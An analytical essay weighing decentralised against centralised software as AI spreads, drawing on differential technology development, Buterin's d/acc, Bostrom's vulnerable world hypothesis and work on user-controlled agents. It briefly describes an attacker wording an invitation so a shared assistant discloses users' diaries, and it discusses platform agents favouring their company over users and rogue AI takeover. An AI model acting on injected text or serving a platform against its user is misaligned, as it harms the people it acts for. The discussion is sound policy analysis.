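# Is decentralised software safer than centralised platforms as AI spreads? The question in terms of differential technology development

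## What the question asks

Differential technology development is a strategy for reducing the dangers of technology by influencing the order in which technologies arrive. Its supporters want vaccines ready before anyone can cheaply engineer a new pathogen, and reliable ways of controlling very capable AI before that AI exists. They tend to assume that somebody will eventually build most things that are possible and useful, so policy can change only the timing.

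There is no settled view on how the strategy applies to ordinary software. Most people write, talk and keep their appointments with programs that belong to a central provider, a company that runs software or an AI model for many users and alone decides how it works and who may use it. Decentralised software can be run, changed and left by its users, or by many separate operators, without one company's permission. Email began as software of this kind. As AI spreads, everyday programs come with assistants that read a person's messages and act in that person's name, so whoever controls the software controls more than before. Should someone who wants to lower risk therefore try to speed up the development of decentralised software relative to centralised software? The answer depends on which parts of the software they mean and what they count as safer.

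### Changing the order of inventions

The term differential technological development comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of ways humanity could destroy itself or its prospects. Bostrom argues that bans are weak because, in a world of many independent states and limited surveillance, somebody will probably develop any technology that promises large profits and needs no rare materials. If that technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild, a single breach could be fatal. Governments and funders have more control over the speed and order in which technologies are developed, so Bostrom proposed slowing down the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, above all any that protect people against other technologies. In biology, that means funding vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delaying biological weapons. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential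 Technological Development*, thinks this is too dismissive of bans and compares them to the locks on a house, which are worth having even though they will not stop a determined burglar.

Part of Bostrom's original proposal is in tension with decentralisation. He wanted defences in place before offensive capabilities reached "many independent powers", because a technology that many people hold is extremely hard to contain. He also listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously, which Nielsen finds remarkable because he expects surveillance to raise risk by default. So differential technology development does not in itself favour spreading control. Vitalik Buterin's d/acc, a programme of speeding up technologies that favour defence and do not concentrate power, adds that preference, which needs a separate argument.

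Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into something a research funder or regulator might use. They define it as looking for chances to affect the relative timing of innovations to reduce a specific risk across a portfolio of technologies. They called it a "principle" in 2022, then more modestly a "consideration" in the December 2023 revision, where it is one lens among others. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), also changed the name. The content is much the same in all three versions, which sort risk-reducing technologies into three types. Sandberg illustrates these types in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter that draws on the joint paper.

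Defensive technologies lower the risk from another technology without altering it. For example, a large enough quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption in use when Sandberg wrote, but new encryption methods can withstand one. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as carbon capture does with a coal plant, or as coded locks did with the nuclear weapons that the United States began fitting them to in the 1960s. The military resented the locks and may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros, which Sandberg takes as a sign that safety added late often achieves little. Substitute technologies deliver the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces fossil fuels.

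Decentralised software is mostly a candidate for the last type. A calendar stored on its owner's laptop does the same job as a hosted one, without a central database to steal. But the classification depends on which risk is being considered. An AI model that anyone can download may be a safer substitute for a hosted one when the concern is corporate surveillance, but a more dangerous one when it is bioterrorism.

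The strategy is useful in practice only if people can foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both conditions sometimes hold. For software, foresight is the harder of the two. Sandberg expects it to work when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology, when improvement comes in small steps, or when the technology spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. It works badly for general-purpose technologies, and Sandberg lists the Internet and encryption among those whose balance of good and harm people still dispute. Even apparently clear cases can be misjudged. Nielsen points out that a missile shield, though it looks purely defensive, may make the country behind it readier to strike first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that attackers as well as defenders can use tools that find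 flaws in software.

Some foresight is still possible. "Decentralisation is good for the world" is about as hard to assess as "the Internet is good for the world", but narrower statements are easier. For example, we can tell that one database holding a million people's diaries is a more attractive target than one person's laptop just from what the two things are.

The best precedent for timing in Sandberg is solar power. Governments and companies paid for it during the many years when it could not compete, and the price of a module fell by about 20% with every doubling of the total shipped. Software has a further advantage, because one willing funder is enough to get a useful program written, even if every other funder has wrongly passed it over. But one actor is also enough to release something harmful, a problem Sandberg discusses as the unilateralist's curse. If many actors can each release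 it and each judges independently whether to do so, the chance that at least one misjudges approaches certainty as their number grows. Released code is also almost impossible to recall. The American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s failed largely because algorithms spread so easily.

AI may also, by itself, upset the order in which technologies arrive. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the possibility that automated research will speed up capabilities more than safety, because safety is harder to measure, and that offensive abilities will therefore arrive before the means to counter them.

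### Who controls what

*Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, Nottingham's advisory memo for the engineers who design Internet protocols, defines centralisation as the ability of one entity, or a small group, to exclusively observe, capture, control or extract rent from some function. This definition depends on who has control, not on the number of machines, though people often mistakenly picture a centralised system as one big machine and a decentralised one as many small machines. A large cloud company, for example, spreads a service over many servers so that a cut cable or a dead disk doesn't stop it. But the servers generally run the same code, and the company's staff command them through one control system, so a single bad change can still bring down the whole service.

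Someone who rents a server in that company's data centre, chooses the software and holds the keys has a good deal of control over the machine, even though someone else owns it. Even on a user's own phone, a program is under central control if the vendor can rewrite it overnight.

Nor does control come as a single lump. For a modern program with an AI assistant it is useful to separate seven layers:

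- Data: who holds the main copy, and who can read it.
- Code: who can change what the program does, and who can refuse a change.
- Identity: who decides that an account is yours, and who can cancel it.
- Hosting: who operates the machines.
- AI model: who holds the trained parameters and sets the limits on their use. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model; a hosted model stays with its provider.
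- Agent: whose instructions win when the AI system takes actions. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) contrasts platform agents, which act for the company that offers them, with agents that the user controls and that have no competing obligations.
- Interface: who decides what the user sees and which programs can connect.

The social network Bluesky is a working example of such a separation. Its design goal is for every part of the system to have several interoperable providers, meaning that separately controlled programs can exchange data and work together (Kleppmann, Frazee and colleagues, *Bluesky and the AT Protocol*, 2024). A user's posts sit on a data server. A relay collects posts from all such servers and passes them to moderation services, feed generators and apps, and any organisation can host any of these, according to *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026), which describes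 a network of astronomy services on the same protocol. Users can also move to another data server and keep their followers, as *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) explains.

Programs find where a person's data is stored by looking up that person's identifier in a directory. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports 66.9 million registered identifiers in one such directory, though these need not all belong to active people. A network can therefore let many hosts store data while relying on a single shared directory for identity. According to Nottingham, efforts to decentralise one part of a system often just move the centralisation elsewhere.

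### One calendar, built three ways

Suppose a group of colleagues shares a calendar and one meeting room. Each has an AI assistant that reads incoming mail, proposes times, accepts invitations and books the room.

The booking is easy with a central provider. One server takes the requests one at a time, checks each for a clash and accepts or rejects it. The MIT lecture notes *Eventual Consistency* treat this as the traditional approach. Everybody sees the same calendar. The provider's staff can also read it unless the design prevents them, and the provider can alter every assistant at once or close an account.

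In a federated version, each organisation runs a calendar server or hires somebody to run one, and the servers exchange invitations under a common standard, much as mail servers exchange mail. The server responsible for the room settles booking clashes. Users who distrust their operator can switch to another, but they still depend on an operator, and operators depend on one another's goodwill. According to Nottingham, a small email operator has little recourse if a large one decides that its messages are unwanted.

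Local-first software goes further. *Local-first software* (Kleppmann, Wiggins and colleagues, 2019) defines it as software that keeps the primary copy of the data on the user's laptop or phone, while servers hold secondary copies that help keep several devices in sync. The paper sets out seven ideals: quick response, access from several devices, offline use, real-time collaboration, longevity, privacy and user control. The calendar would keep working on a plane, and after its maker had gone bankrupt. The servers could store encrypted copies that their operators cannot read. In 2019 the paper found many technologies that met some of the ideals but none that met them all.

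A drawback of software that works offline is that two colleagues on different trains can both book the same meeting room for ten o'clock on Tuesday, and the clash appears only when their copies of the calendar sync. *Managing Update Conflicts in Bayou, a Weakly Connected Replicated Storage System*, by Terry, Theimer and colleagues, describes work on this problem at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto in the 1990s. In Bayou, each change carries a check for conflicts and a merge procedure for resolving them. A booking might check whether ten o'clock is still free and try eleven if it is not. The booking stays tentative until the system commits it, and a person has to settle some conflicts. Lecture slides from KAUST, a Saudi university, point out that when copies disagree, people may double-book a room or avoid one that is empty. An AI assistant makes the tentative period more awkward, since it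 may send a dozen confirmations for a booking that later moves.

The privacy gain also depends on where the assistant's model runs. The diary can stay on the laptop if the assistant runs an open-weight model there, but with a hosted model, parts of the diary leave the device whenever the assistant needs them, so the user again relies on a central provider, at a different layer. The table shows a fairly pure form of each design, and real products combine features from different columns.

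| Layer | Central provider | Federated | Local-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Provider's database | Each organisation's server | Each user's device, with encrypted copies elsewhere |
| Code | Provider changes it for everyone | Each operator chooses when to update | User chooses when to update |
| Identity | Account with the provider | Address at an organisation | Key on the device, or a shared directory |
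| Hosting | Provider | Many operators | Optional helper servers |
| AI model | Provider's own | Operator's choice | Open-weight on the device, or hosted |
| Agent | Answers to the provider | Answers to the operator | Answers to the user |
| Interface | Provider's app | Any compatible app | Any compatible app |

### What "safer" may refer to

A "safer" calendar could be one that reduces any of four harms, and how these designs rank depends on which harm is meant.

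Self-run software, which a person or organisation operates on machines it controls, starts at a disadvantage against small, frequent losses, such as those from a stolen laptop with no backup or an unpatched server. In their article on local-first software, Kleppmann and colleagues accept that ownership brings responsibility for backups and protection against ransomware, and they defend this trade-off for professional and creative users with work they care about. The trade-off is less obviously suitable for someone who only wants to check the time of a dentist appointment.

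Rare failures that hit everyone are a separate worry. If a million people use the same assistant and an attacker finds wording for an invitation that makes it disclose their diaries, all of them are exposed on the same day. Nottingham lists this under monoculture, where scale turns a minor flaw into a widespread one. Decentralisation helps only to the extent that the separate systems differ. A million laptops that all run one open-weight model may be vulnerable to the same attack. This would be a common-cause failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a component, a supplier, a flaw or a model. Nottingham also grants that decentralised systems may be slower to react to a problem that affects the whole, and may contain more vulnerabilities in total.

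Decentralisers most often want to prevent abuse of power by whoever is in control. An intermediary can watch people and shape or refuse what they do. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* predicts that AI agents will bring heavier surveillance, firmer control over users' attention, higher transaction charges and stricter policing of behaviour. A controller can also cause harm without malice. Kleppmann and colleagues recount that in October 2017 several people lost access to their own Google Docs files because an automated system had wrongly flagged the files as abusive. Federation divides this power among many operators, so each has less of it, but some of them will be worse than a large company, though easier to leave.

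The remaining harm is catastrophic misuse by outsiders, such as a group that uses an AI model to help make a pathogen. This risk depends on the model layer and hardly at all on how a calendar is built, because a provider can refuse requests and cut off users when it hosts a model, but not when people run downloaded copies. Defensive technology might make up for this loss of control, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on it, arguing that defences would have to be good enough in every relevant domain, against every weapon of mass destruction.

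These harms therefore arise at different layers. Someone could consistently want diaries stored on laptops, agents controlled by their users, and the most dangerous models held securely by a few companies. A single verdict on "decentralised software" would hide that option. It would also hide disagreements about values, since two people could agree on all the facts about breaches and outages and still differ over how many lost files they would accept for a slightly smaller chance of catastrophe.

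### Three claims that can fail separately

Even for one layer and one harm, the case for speeding up decentralised software needs three things to be true.

Most of the available evidence bears on the claim that decentralised software is safer. Simple models of failure can show which assumptions the answer depends on, especially the assumption that separate systems fail independently. Controlled experiments can compare one shared AI system with many user-controlled ones. The evidence also includes records of security failures and abuse, both in software that people run themselves and at central providers, and whatever can be learned about the misuse that control over AI models prevents. Records from one side alone settle little, because cloud companies with a long list of breaches could still be safer per user than decentralised software.

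*Research and funding can shift software towards it.* Even if local-first calendars were safer in every respect, people might still prefer a more convenient one, and the funding would produce good prototypes that few people use. Or the shift may be coming anyway, as AI lowers the cost of building one's own software, in which case funding would add little. Adoption data can help test the claim, but a rise in adoption would not by itself show that funding caused it. Cheaper code also doesn't remove every obstacle. In an essay on software that users can reshape, quoted by Willison (2025), the research group Ink & Switch calls AI code generation promising but not enough by itself. The group considers it an open question how people could adjust the tools they already have, or make AI-generated ones work together over shared data. Starting late is another difficulty, because central platforms already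 dominate many fields. The original abstract of the joint paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), included the claim that the strategy can still be useful late in a harmful technology's spread, but the 2023 revision of the abstract omits that sentence.

*The shift would last.* The Web looked like a decentralising force in its early years, but large sites came to dominate social networking and online markets through network effects, the advantage a service gains from already having many users. This drift of users, data or decisions back towards a few operators is called recentralisation. Evidence on whether it would happen again includes studies of where people end up in nominally open systems and the effects of rules that force platforms to let other programs connect.

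Some uses of differential technology development don't need that last claim. If a vaccine arrives two years before the pathogen, that lead is most of the benefit people wanted. A temporary lead for decentralised software might also be enough against a temporary danger, such as a few years in which AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them. It would do much less against abuse of power, because a company that regains control after ten years can start abusing it then.

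## Arguments for spreading control and for keeping it central

People who want control over software spread widely and people who want it kept in a few hands often both fear that new technology will make it easy for somebody to do enormous harm. Supporters of decentralisation mostly think that person is likely to be whoever holds power at the centre, while their opponents think it is likely to be one of the billions of people outside it.

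### Defence and decentralisation together

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, introduced d/acc in a November 2023 essay. "Acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. He was reacting to plans for saving the world that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" (quoted, with much of the essay, in Nielsen 2023, *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*). OpenAI was then serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin feared that similar management technology would let a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, repress a whole country. Dictators have so far needed soldiers willing to obey, and robot armies would remove that check.

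Buterin, in *d/acc* (2025), restated the case a year later. It runs roughly as follows:

- Premise 1: Where attack is easier than defence, people face either repeated catastrophes or rule by a strong protector.
- Premise 2: A strong protector is dangerous too, because nobody can stop it when it makes mistakes or turns abusive.
- Premise 3: Inventors and funders can make defence easier using tools that need no central authority.
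- Conclusion: They should speed up technologies that both favour defence and spread power.

Buterin's model is Switzerland, which is hard to invade and easy to trade with, and which he considers close to a classical-liberal ideal. But one country is weak evidence that being hard to invade leads to liberal government, and Afghanistan is a counterexample.

Buterin wants control to be widely spread and defence to be easier than attack, because each fails without the other. If everybody has powerful tools but attack is still easier, no single group rules the world. However, a catastrophe could come at any time, and sooner or later somebody offers protection and makes their own power permanent. Buterin adds that this approach has no good answer to AI systems disempowering humanity as a whole.

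Even if a central authority builds excellent defences, Buterin objects that "the center is often itself the source of risk". He takes his examples from Covid: governments funded research that may have started the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus is airborne, and compulsory measures provoked a political backlash that could last for decades. The origin of the pandemic is still in dispute, and although the other examples show that authorities made mistakes, they don't show that scattered groups would have made fewer.

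Buterin also imagines how d/acc might work in 2042. A new virus appears. People's pocket air testers get a software update to detect it, and any modern medical facility can follow open instructions for making a vaccine. An AI assistant running on its owner's device recommends restaurants with clean air, using readings from thousands of other people's sensors, while cryptography keeps their data private. About 60% of people follow their tester's instructions to wear a mask or stay at home, and the outbreak ends.

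Having 60% of people take part could be enough. If they pass on nothing and everyone else carries on as before, each infected person infects 40% as many others. The outbreak then shrinks as long as filtered air had already brought the number each person infects below 2.5 before they took part. So this defence can work even if a large minority ignore it, and nobody has to force them.

The weak point of the argument is the link between defence and decentralisation. Buterin sees an inherent tie, because decentralised and democratic politics does best when defence is easy. That may well be true, but it only means that defence helps decentralisation, not that decentralised tools help defence. *reply to vitalik on d acc* (2025), a short online response, distinguishes between how large a group is needed to deploy a technology and whether the technology is better for defence or offence. A nerve agent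 that anyone could make in a kitchen would be about as decentralised as a technology can get, but it would favour offence.

Buterin has also seen that decentralised groups can be bad at dealing with harm. Gitcoin Grants, a programme he advised, distributes money to public projects by quadratic funding, a matching scheme in which the number of donors counts for more than the size of their donations. He proposed letting people pay to reduce the funding for projects they thought harmful. In the passage that Nielsen quotes, he recalls that lots of people hated the idea. He concluded that groups find it much harder to respond to bad things than to good ones, and that this is why even very democratic organisations often leave such decisions to a central board. In software, those decisions include banning fraudsters and removing abusive posts, which are a large part of keeping users safe.

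The technology is also hard to fund. Buterin acknowledges that removing central points of control interferes with many business models, and that the leading projects in most d/acc fields are proprietary. Quadratic funding can favour popular projects and give nothing to obscure but essential components. He proposes "deep funding", in which jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much, and competing AI models extend their answers to thousands of other projects. If that doesn't work, there may be nobody to build the technologies d/acc favours, even if they are the right ones.

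### Why power might concentrate anyway

Buterin's *Balance of power* (December 2025) argues that power will tend to concentrate even if nobody sets out to abuse it. Large organisations can do many things more cheaply than small ones and can spend the savings on growing further. Suppose one company is twice the size of its rival and therefore grows by 20% a year while the rival grows by 10%. After ten years, it will be nearly five times the rival's size.

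The spread of products used to work against this, because a competitor could buy a machine, take it apart and learn to build a better one. But products now spread without giving users control of the technology. Someone who uses a hosted AI assistant gets its answers, while the model stays on the company's servers. Buterin concludes that societies need to force diffusion, for instance with rules that make leading companies open up what they have built. He also wants interoperability without permission, so that developers can connect their programs to a platform even if its owner objects.

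Forced diffusion may not leave power less concentrated. Only an authority stronger than a large company can make it share, so reducing the company's power may require giving the state more. Forced sharing could also spread knowledge of how to build cyberweapons as easily as knowledge of how to build harmless software, such as a calendar. If newcomers connect to a platform without permission, they don't need a strong regulator, but the platform can change its software to lock them out. The compounding is also only a tendency, since large organisations often become slow and a company that grows faster at first may not do so for long.

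Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument about what they call the intelligence curse. Governments and companies currently have selfish reasons to invest in people, because they need people's work. Those reasons weaken if AI can do the work instead, much as a government funded by oil can neglect its citizens. Good laws could protect people for a while, but Drago and Laine doubt that those laws would last once powerful institutions no longer needed people. They therefore want to spread AI that makes people more productive, such as models that a small business can adapt to its own knowledge, and to slow the move to AI that replaces people.

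Their programme is to avert catastrophes, diffuse AI and democratise institutions. Averting catastrophes is meant partly to protect the other two aims, since frightened people accept emergency powers and governments are slow to give them back. They favour measures such as monitoring wastewater for pathogens and using AI to rewrite old, insecure code. They would also oblige companies that synthesise DNA to check who their customers are, so even this strongly decentralist programme relies on a few companies to control access to synthetic DNA.

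Drago and Laine admit that making people more productive will not keep them economically useful forever, but they hope it will do so for years, long enough for many people to acquire a share of the AI economy. That share would keep its value only if courts and governments enforced it, and these are among the institutions whose incentives they expect to weaken. They also concede that the case for diffusion depends on how fast an AI system could improve itself. If a rogue system could become overwhelmingly powerful very quickly, the priority would be to prevent anyone from creating one, which favours having few developers. If it improved more slowly, it would have more difficulty taking over a world full of other capable systems.

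### Agents that answer to their users

The argument for user-controlled agents needs neither a catastrophe nor mass unemployment. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar start from the ordinary conflict of interest between a customer and a middleman:

- Premise 1: AI agents will eventually do most of what people now do online.
- Premise 2: An agent controlled by a platform company will favour the company when its interests and the user's conflict.
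- Premise 3: It will be better at this than today's websites are, and harder to leave.
- Conclusion: Researchers and governments should promote agents that users control.

The argument for spreading control depends heavily on the claim that platform agents will be worse than websites. Existing recommendation systems influence people statistically. Very few people click on any given advertisement, so the effect on one person is usually slight. An agent that has handled someone's messages and purchases for years would know that person as well as a close friend does, and could choose the best time to influence them. People can also bypass today's middlemen, for example by arranging a second stay in a rented flat directly with the owner, but someone whose agent makes all the bookings may never think of doing so. Switching to another agent would also be harder than leaving a website, because the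 new agent would have to learn about the person from the beginning.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service*, argue that better models will not fix the conflict between users' interests and platforms' interests. "A more capable model is not a more benevolent model", they write, because it pursues whatever objective its owner has set, only more effectively. Their example is a student who would benefit from an hour of concentrated work, and a video service that earns more if the student keeps watching.

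They also argue that a platform cannot give reliable help, even if the company running it wants to, because it only has data on what happens inside its own product. The student's meetings, location and budget are all available on the student's device, where an agent could use them without sending them anywhere. This is plausible for small tasks, but a company that makes both the phone's operating system and its assistant may have access to nearly as much. Some of the paper's contributors work at Huawei, which sells phones and so stands to gain from AI that runs on the device.

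Both papers predict what companies will do and offer little evidence of harm from agents already in use. The predictions follow from incentives that platforms clearly have. They would be wrong if customers could tell which agents were loyal to them and switched to those, or if selling subscriptions earned platforms more than selling influence.

A more troubling objection is that a user-controlled agent also serves bad users. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar concede that a decentralised economy of agents would be riskier as well as more liberal. They call for credentials that show what an agent can do and who is accountable for it, and for clearinghouses that would secure transactions and offer recourse when an agent cheats. They argue that the clearinghouses would not become the new platforms, because they would perform one function where a platform bundles many. But payment networks also perform a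 fairly narrow function, and a shop that loses access to them is still in serious trouble.

Loyalty is an unsolved technical problem, since nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will follow its user's wishes. The companies that build loyal agents will also be tempted by the profits that made earlier companies disloyal. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar answer that, with suitable safeguards, user-controlled agents would still be a Pareto improvement on platform agents, meaning that some people would be better off and nobody worse off. That claim is too strong, since they grant that such agents may embolden malicious users, whose victims would be worse off. The paper better supports the weaker claim that most users would gain.

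### One person in a million

Bostrom, whose 2002 paper proposed differential technology development, has also explained why it might not be enough. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he imagines that anybody could have made an atomic bomb by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. In his scenario, secrecy fails because other physicists make the same discovery, and governments cannot confiscate all the glass and batteries. Extortionists, fanatics and people who want to see what will happen destroy many cities.

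Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have very varied motives. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

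For decentralised software, the relevant version of the argument is the one about small groups:

- Premise 1: Some future technology will let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction.
- Premise 2: In a large population, a few people would use it even at great cost to themselves.
- Premise 3: Punishment does not deter those people, and restricting information or materials fails when both are easy to find.
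- Conclusion: Once such a technology is widely available, civilisation survives only if states can prevent its use almost perfectly.

Bostrom calls the people who would use a technology capable of devastating civilisation the "apocalyptic residual", and thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million. In a world of eight billion people, that makes over 8,000. He estimates that persuading half of them to change their minds would remove only 5 to 10% of the risk. Nobody knows whether it would take one attacker to devastate civilisation or many thousands, so he spreads his guess evenly across several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of attackers reduces it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 5 to 10% of a range of three to six orders. Central control is attractive because it could reduce the number of people with access by much more. Going from ten million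 people to ten, for example, is a reduction of six orders of magnitude.

How much control is needed depends on the technology. For DNA synthesis, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored providers could sell the service, so that nobody else needs to own a machine. Customers could still order DNA, but the provider could refuse dangerous orders, much as the host of an AI model can refuse a request. His "High-tech Panopticon" is at the other extreme. Everybody would wear a collar with cameras and microphones, and AI would watch for signs of an attack. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of global output. An encrypted diary on one's own laptop would not stay private, because the cameras could see the screen.

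Bostrom still supports differential technology development as a way of buying time, but he points out that it is no solution by itself if destruction keeps its advantage once technology is mature. This is his main disagreement with Buterin. Buterin imagines a pandemic in which the defence works although 40% of people ignore it, while Bostrom imagines a nuclear world in which it fails if one person in a million gets through. People who expect most future dangers to be like the pandemic have good reason to prefer d/acc, but if they expect even one to be like the glass-and-metal bomb, they have good reason to want more central control over that one.

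Bostrom doesn't claim that his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more doubtful. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post named after Bostrom's paper, Hanson writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming more destructive. He cites a 2018 comment by Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Sandberg plotted an index of weapon lethality that rises steeply through history up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and heavier weapons need large support teams.

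This is a good answer to anyone who thinks history already shows the world becoming vulnerable, but a weaker one to Bostrom, because a technology with no precedent would not show up in the data until somebody used it. Hanson also objects, independently of the trend, that extreme cases make bad policy, and that in some extreme scenarios too much government causes the disaster. Anyone who counts only the unlikely catastrophes that more control would prevent will always want more control.

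### If there are only a few years

Critics from the AI safety community accept much of d/acc but doubt that there is time for it. Vaccines, secure computers and better institutions might take half a century to build and spread. If AI as capable as people is three years away and superintelligence comes three years after that, most of these will arrive too late. In that case, the critics argue, speeding up good technologies isn't enough, and governments must also use powerful regulation to slow down dangerous ones. In January 2025, Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his original essay and admitted that the essay had offered only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

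Buterin remains wary of detailed rules. A Californian bill, SB-1047, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a very good model for about $6 million, and developers began to shift spending from training models to running them, so the threshold already looked out of date. Buterin also thinks militaries are the most likely cause of a superintelligence disaster, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

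His first choice is therefore liability, which makes people pay for the damage they cause without specifying how they must prevent it. He would hold the users of AI liable, because they decide what it does, and also the companies that deploy or develop it, because they are more likely to have the money. He describes this as a kind of tax on control, because people may build things they don't control, but if they keep control, they must use some of it for the public's purposes. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system hacks it and uses it in a catastrophe, so that everyone has a reason to secure their machines.

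Under these rules, a person who runs an AI assistant at home is both its user and its deployer, and might bear both kinds of liability. If owners must pay when an AI system takes over their equipment, someone with a neglected home server faces a risk that a large provider's customer does not. Buterin calls this rule very friendly to d/acc, and it would favour defence, but it could also push cautious people away from decentralised software and towards central providers.

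If liability is too weak, Buterin would build the capacity for a pause that cuts the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. One version would put a trusted chip in every industrial AI computer. The computer would keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the signers could not keep one country's machines running while stopping others. Consumer hardware would be exempt.

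This is a large concession for a decentraliser, since any of the three bodies could stop nearly all large-scale AI computing by refusing to sign. But their power is narrow because, unlike the High-tech Panopticon, they could not read anyone's data, choose what models may say or punish a particular company.

Buterin acknowledges that both measures have gaps. Liability does not reach militaries that are above the law, and what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years, which the pause would not cover. So the measures can only give people more time to build better defences. They answer the objection about short timelines only if one or two extra years make a real difference. Buterin thinks they could, because a year of "wartime mode" might achieve as much as a century of complacency. That is a guess about how societies behave under threat, and if they respond slowly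 to a pause, the objection still holds.

### Do user-controlled tools favour defence?

Buterin wants tools that, by their nature, help people who build and protect things more than people who destroy them. People who argue for spreading control often apply a looser standard, assuming that tools in users' hands mostly protect people.

An encrypted calendar stored on its owner's laptop meets this standard fairly well. It keeps thieves and companies from reading the owner's appointments, and an attacker would gain little from using such a calendar. It hides a criminal's appointments as well as a dissident's, but it doesn't help the criminal do anything new.

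AI agents are much harder to classify. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar want agents that can visit platforms for their users, extract what is useful and leave the advertising and tracking behind, and they want regulators to stop platforms from blocking such agents. The same ability would let a spammer's agents collect addresses or open fake accounts. Platforms block automated visitors partly to protect profits and partly to protect users, and a rule against blocking has to distinguish between these purposes. The proposed credentials might make that possible if criminals cannot easily get them.

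It matters whom a tool defends and against whom. An agent controlled by its user may defend the user well against the platform but do nothing to protect a stranger it writes to. Putting a tool under the user's control also doesn't change what the tool can do. A program that finds software flaws is as useful to an attacker when it runs on a laptop as when it runs in a data centre.

### Is the centre trustworthy?

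The case for central control in turn assumes that the people in charge will use their power well. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could help despots resist rebellion. He also acknowledges that a world government could become a single point of failure, because a regime captured by a pernicious ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He says little more about such dangers because he thinks they are already well known. Hanson criticises this omission.

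Strong central control could also make some catastrophes more likely. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. Better domestic surveillance might stop a lone attacker while making the state more prepared for war. The argument from small groups therefore supports a particular kind of prevention, but is not a general reason to give more power to governments or companies.

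Still, central providers have behaved better than their power alone would suggest. Nielsen is puzzled that Apple, Google and Microsoft "aren't a lot worse than they are". He writes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about East Germans, yet it does not behave like the Stasi. The usual explanations are that Apple has no prisons and that customers can leave. Nielsen finds both largely unconvincing, since companies can legally do some very harmful things and customers would find it hard to avoid all three companies.

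Whatever the explanation, it matters whether it will still hold when the same companies supply agents that act for people. If fear of losing customers restrains a provider, an agent that is hard to leave weakens that restraint. Automating jobs could also weaken it if the provider is restrained by staff who refuse to do harmful things, much as Buterin fears that robots will remove the check that soldiers place on a dictator.

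The argument for central control requires only that the centre do less harm than the people it stops would have done, not that it be trustworthy. This is easiest to believe when the centre's power is narrow and the harm it prevents is enormous, as with a DNA company that may refuse orders for dangerous sequences. It is much harder to believe of a company that reads everyone's calendar to catch a few fraudsters.

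### Judging the two properties separately

Buterin is as critical of careless decentralisers as he is of centralisers. He notes that some people who call themselves d/acc describe their focus as "OFFENSE". Others are excited about "decentralized AI" but, in his view, pay too little attention to defence. His programme therefore supports decentralised software only if it also makes people harder to attack.

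The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Many people control it | A few organisations control it |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly helps defenders | Encrypted calendar on the owner's laptop | Screening of DNA orders by a few suppliers |
| Mostly helps attackers | Free program that writes and sends scam messages | Spyware that one company leases to governments |

Buterin wants more of what is in the top-left box. Bostrom's argument supports the top-right box in cases where one attacker could kill millions. Neither has a reason to speed up the bottom row, and they could agree about all four examples. The serious disagreement is over general-purpose tools, above all capable AI models, which help both defenders and attackers and so don't fit in any one box.

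A program can move from one row to another without changing owners. Suppose someone who runs their own calendar server turns off automatic updates so that no vendor can change the software overnight. This gives them more control, but if they forget to install the next security fix, the server becomes easier to break into, and an attacker can use it to reach the colleagues who share the calendar.

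## Simple models of how each architecture fails

A neglected calendar server usually harms the few people who depend on it, while a fault at a large provider can harm all its customers on the same day. Four small models help compare these risks. They show which inputs change the answer, but they don't estimate how dangerous any real software is, because their inputs are illustrative round numbers, not measurements.

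### One large failure or many small ones

Suppose 1,000 organisations each need a calendar. If they all use one provider, there is a 1% chance each year of a failure that affects them all. If each runs its own system, each system has a 3% chance of failing, independently of the others.

The expected number of victims is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 a year with the provider and 1,000 × 0.03 = 30 with self-run systems. The provider is therefore safer if harm is proportional to the number of victims.

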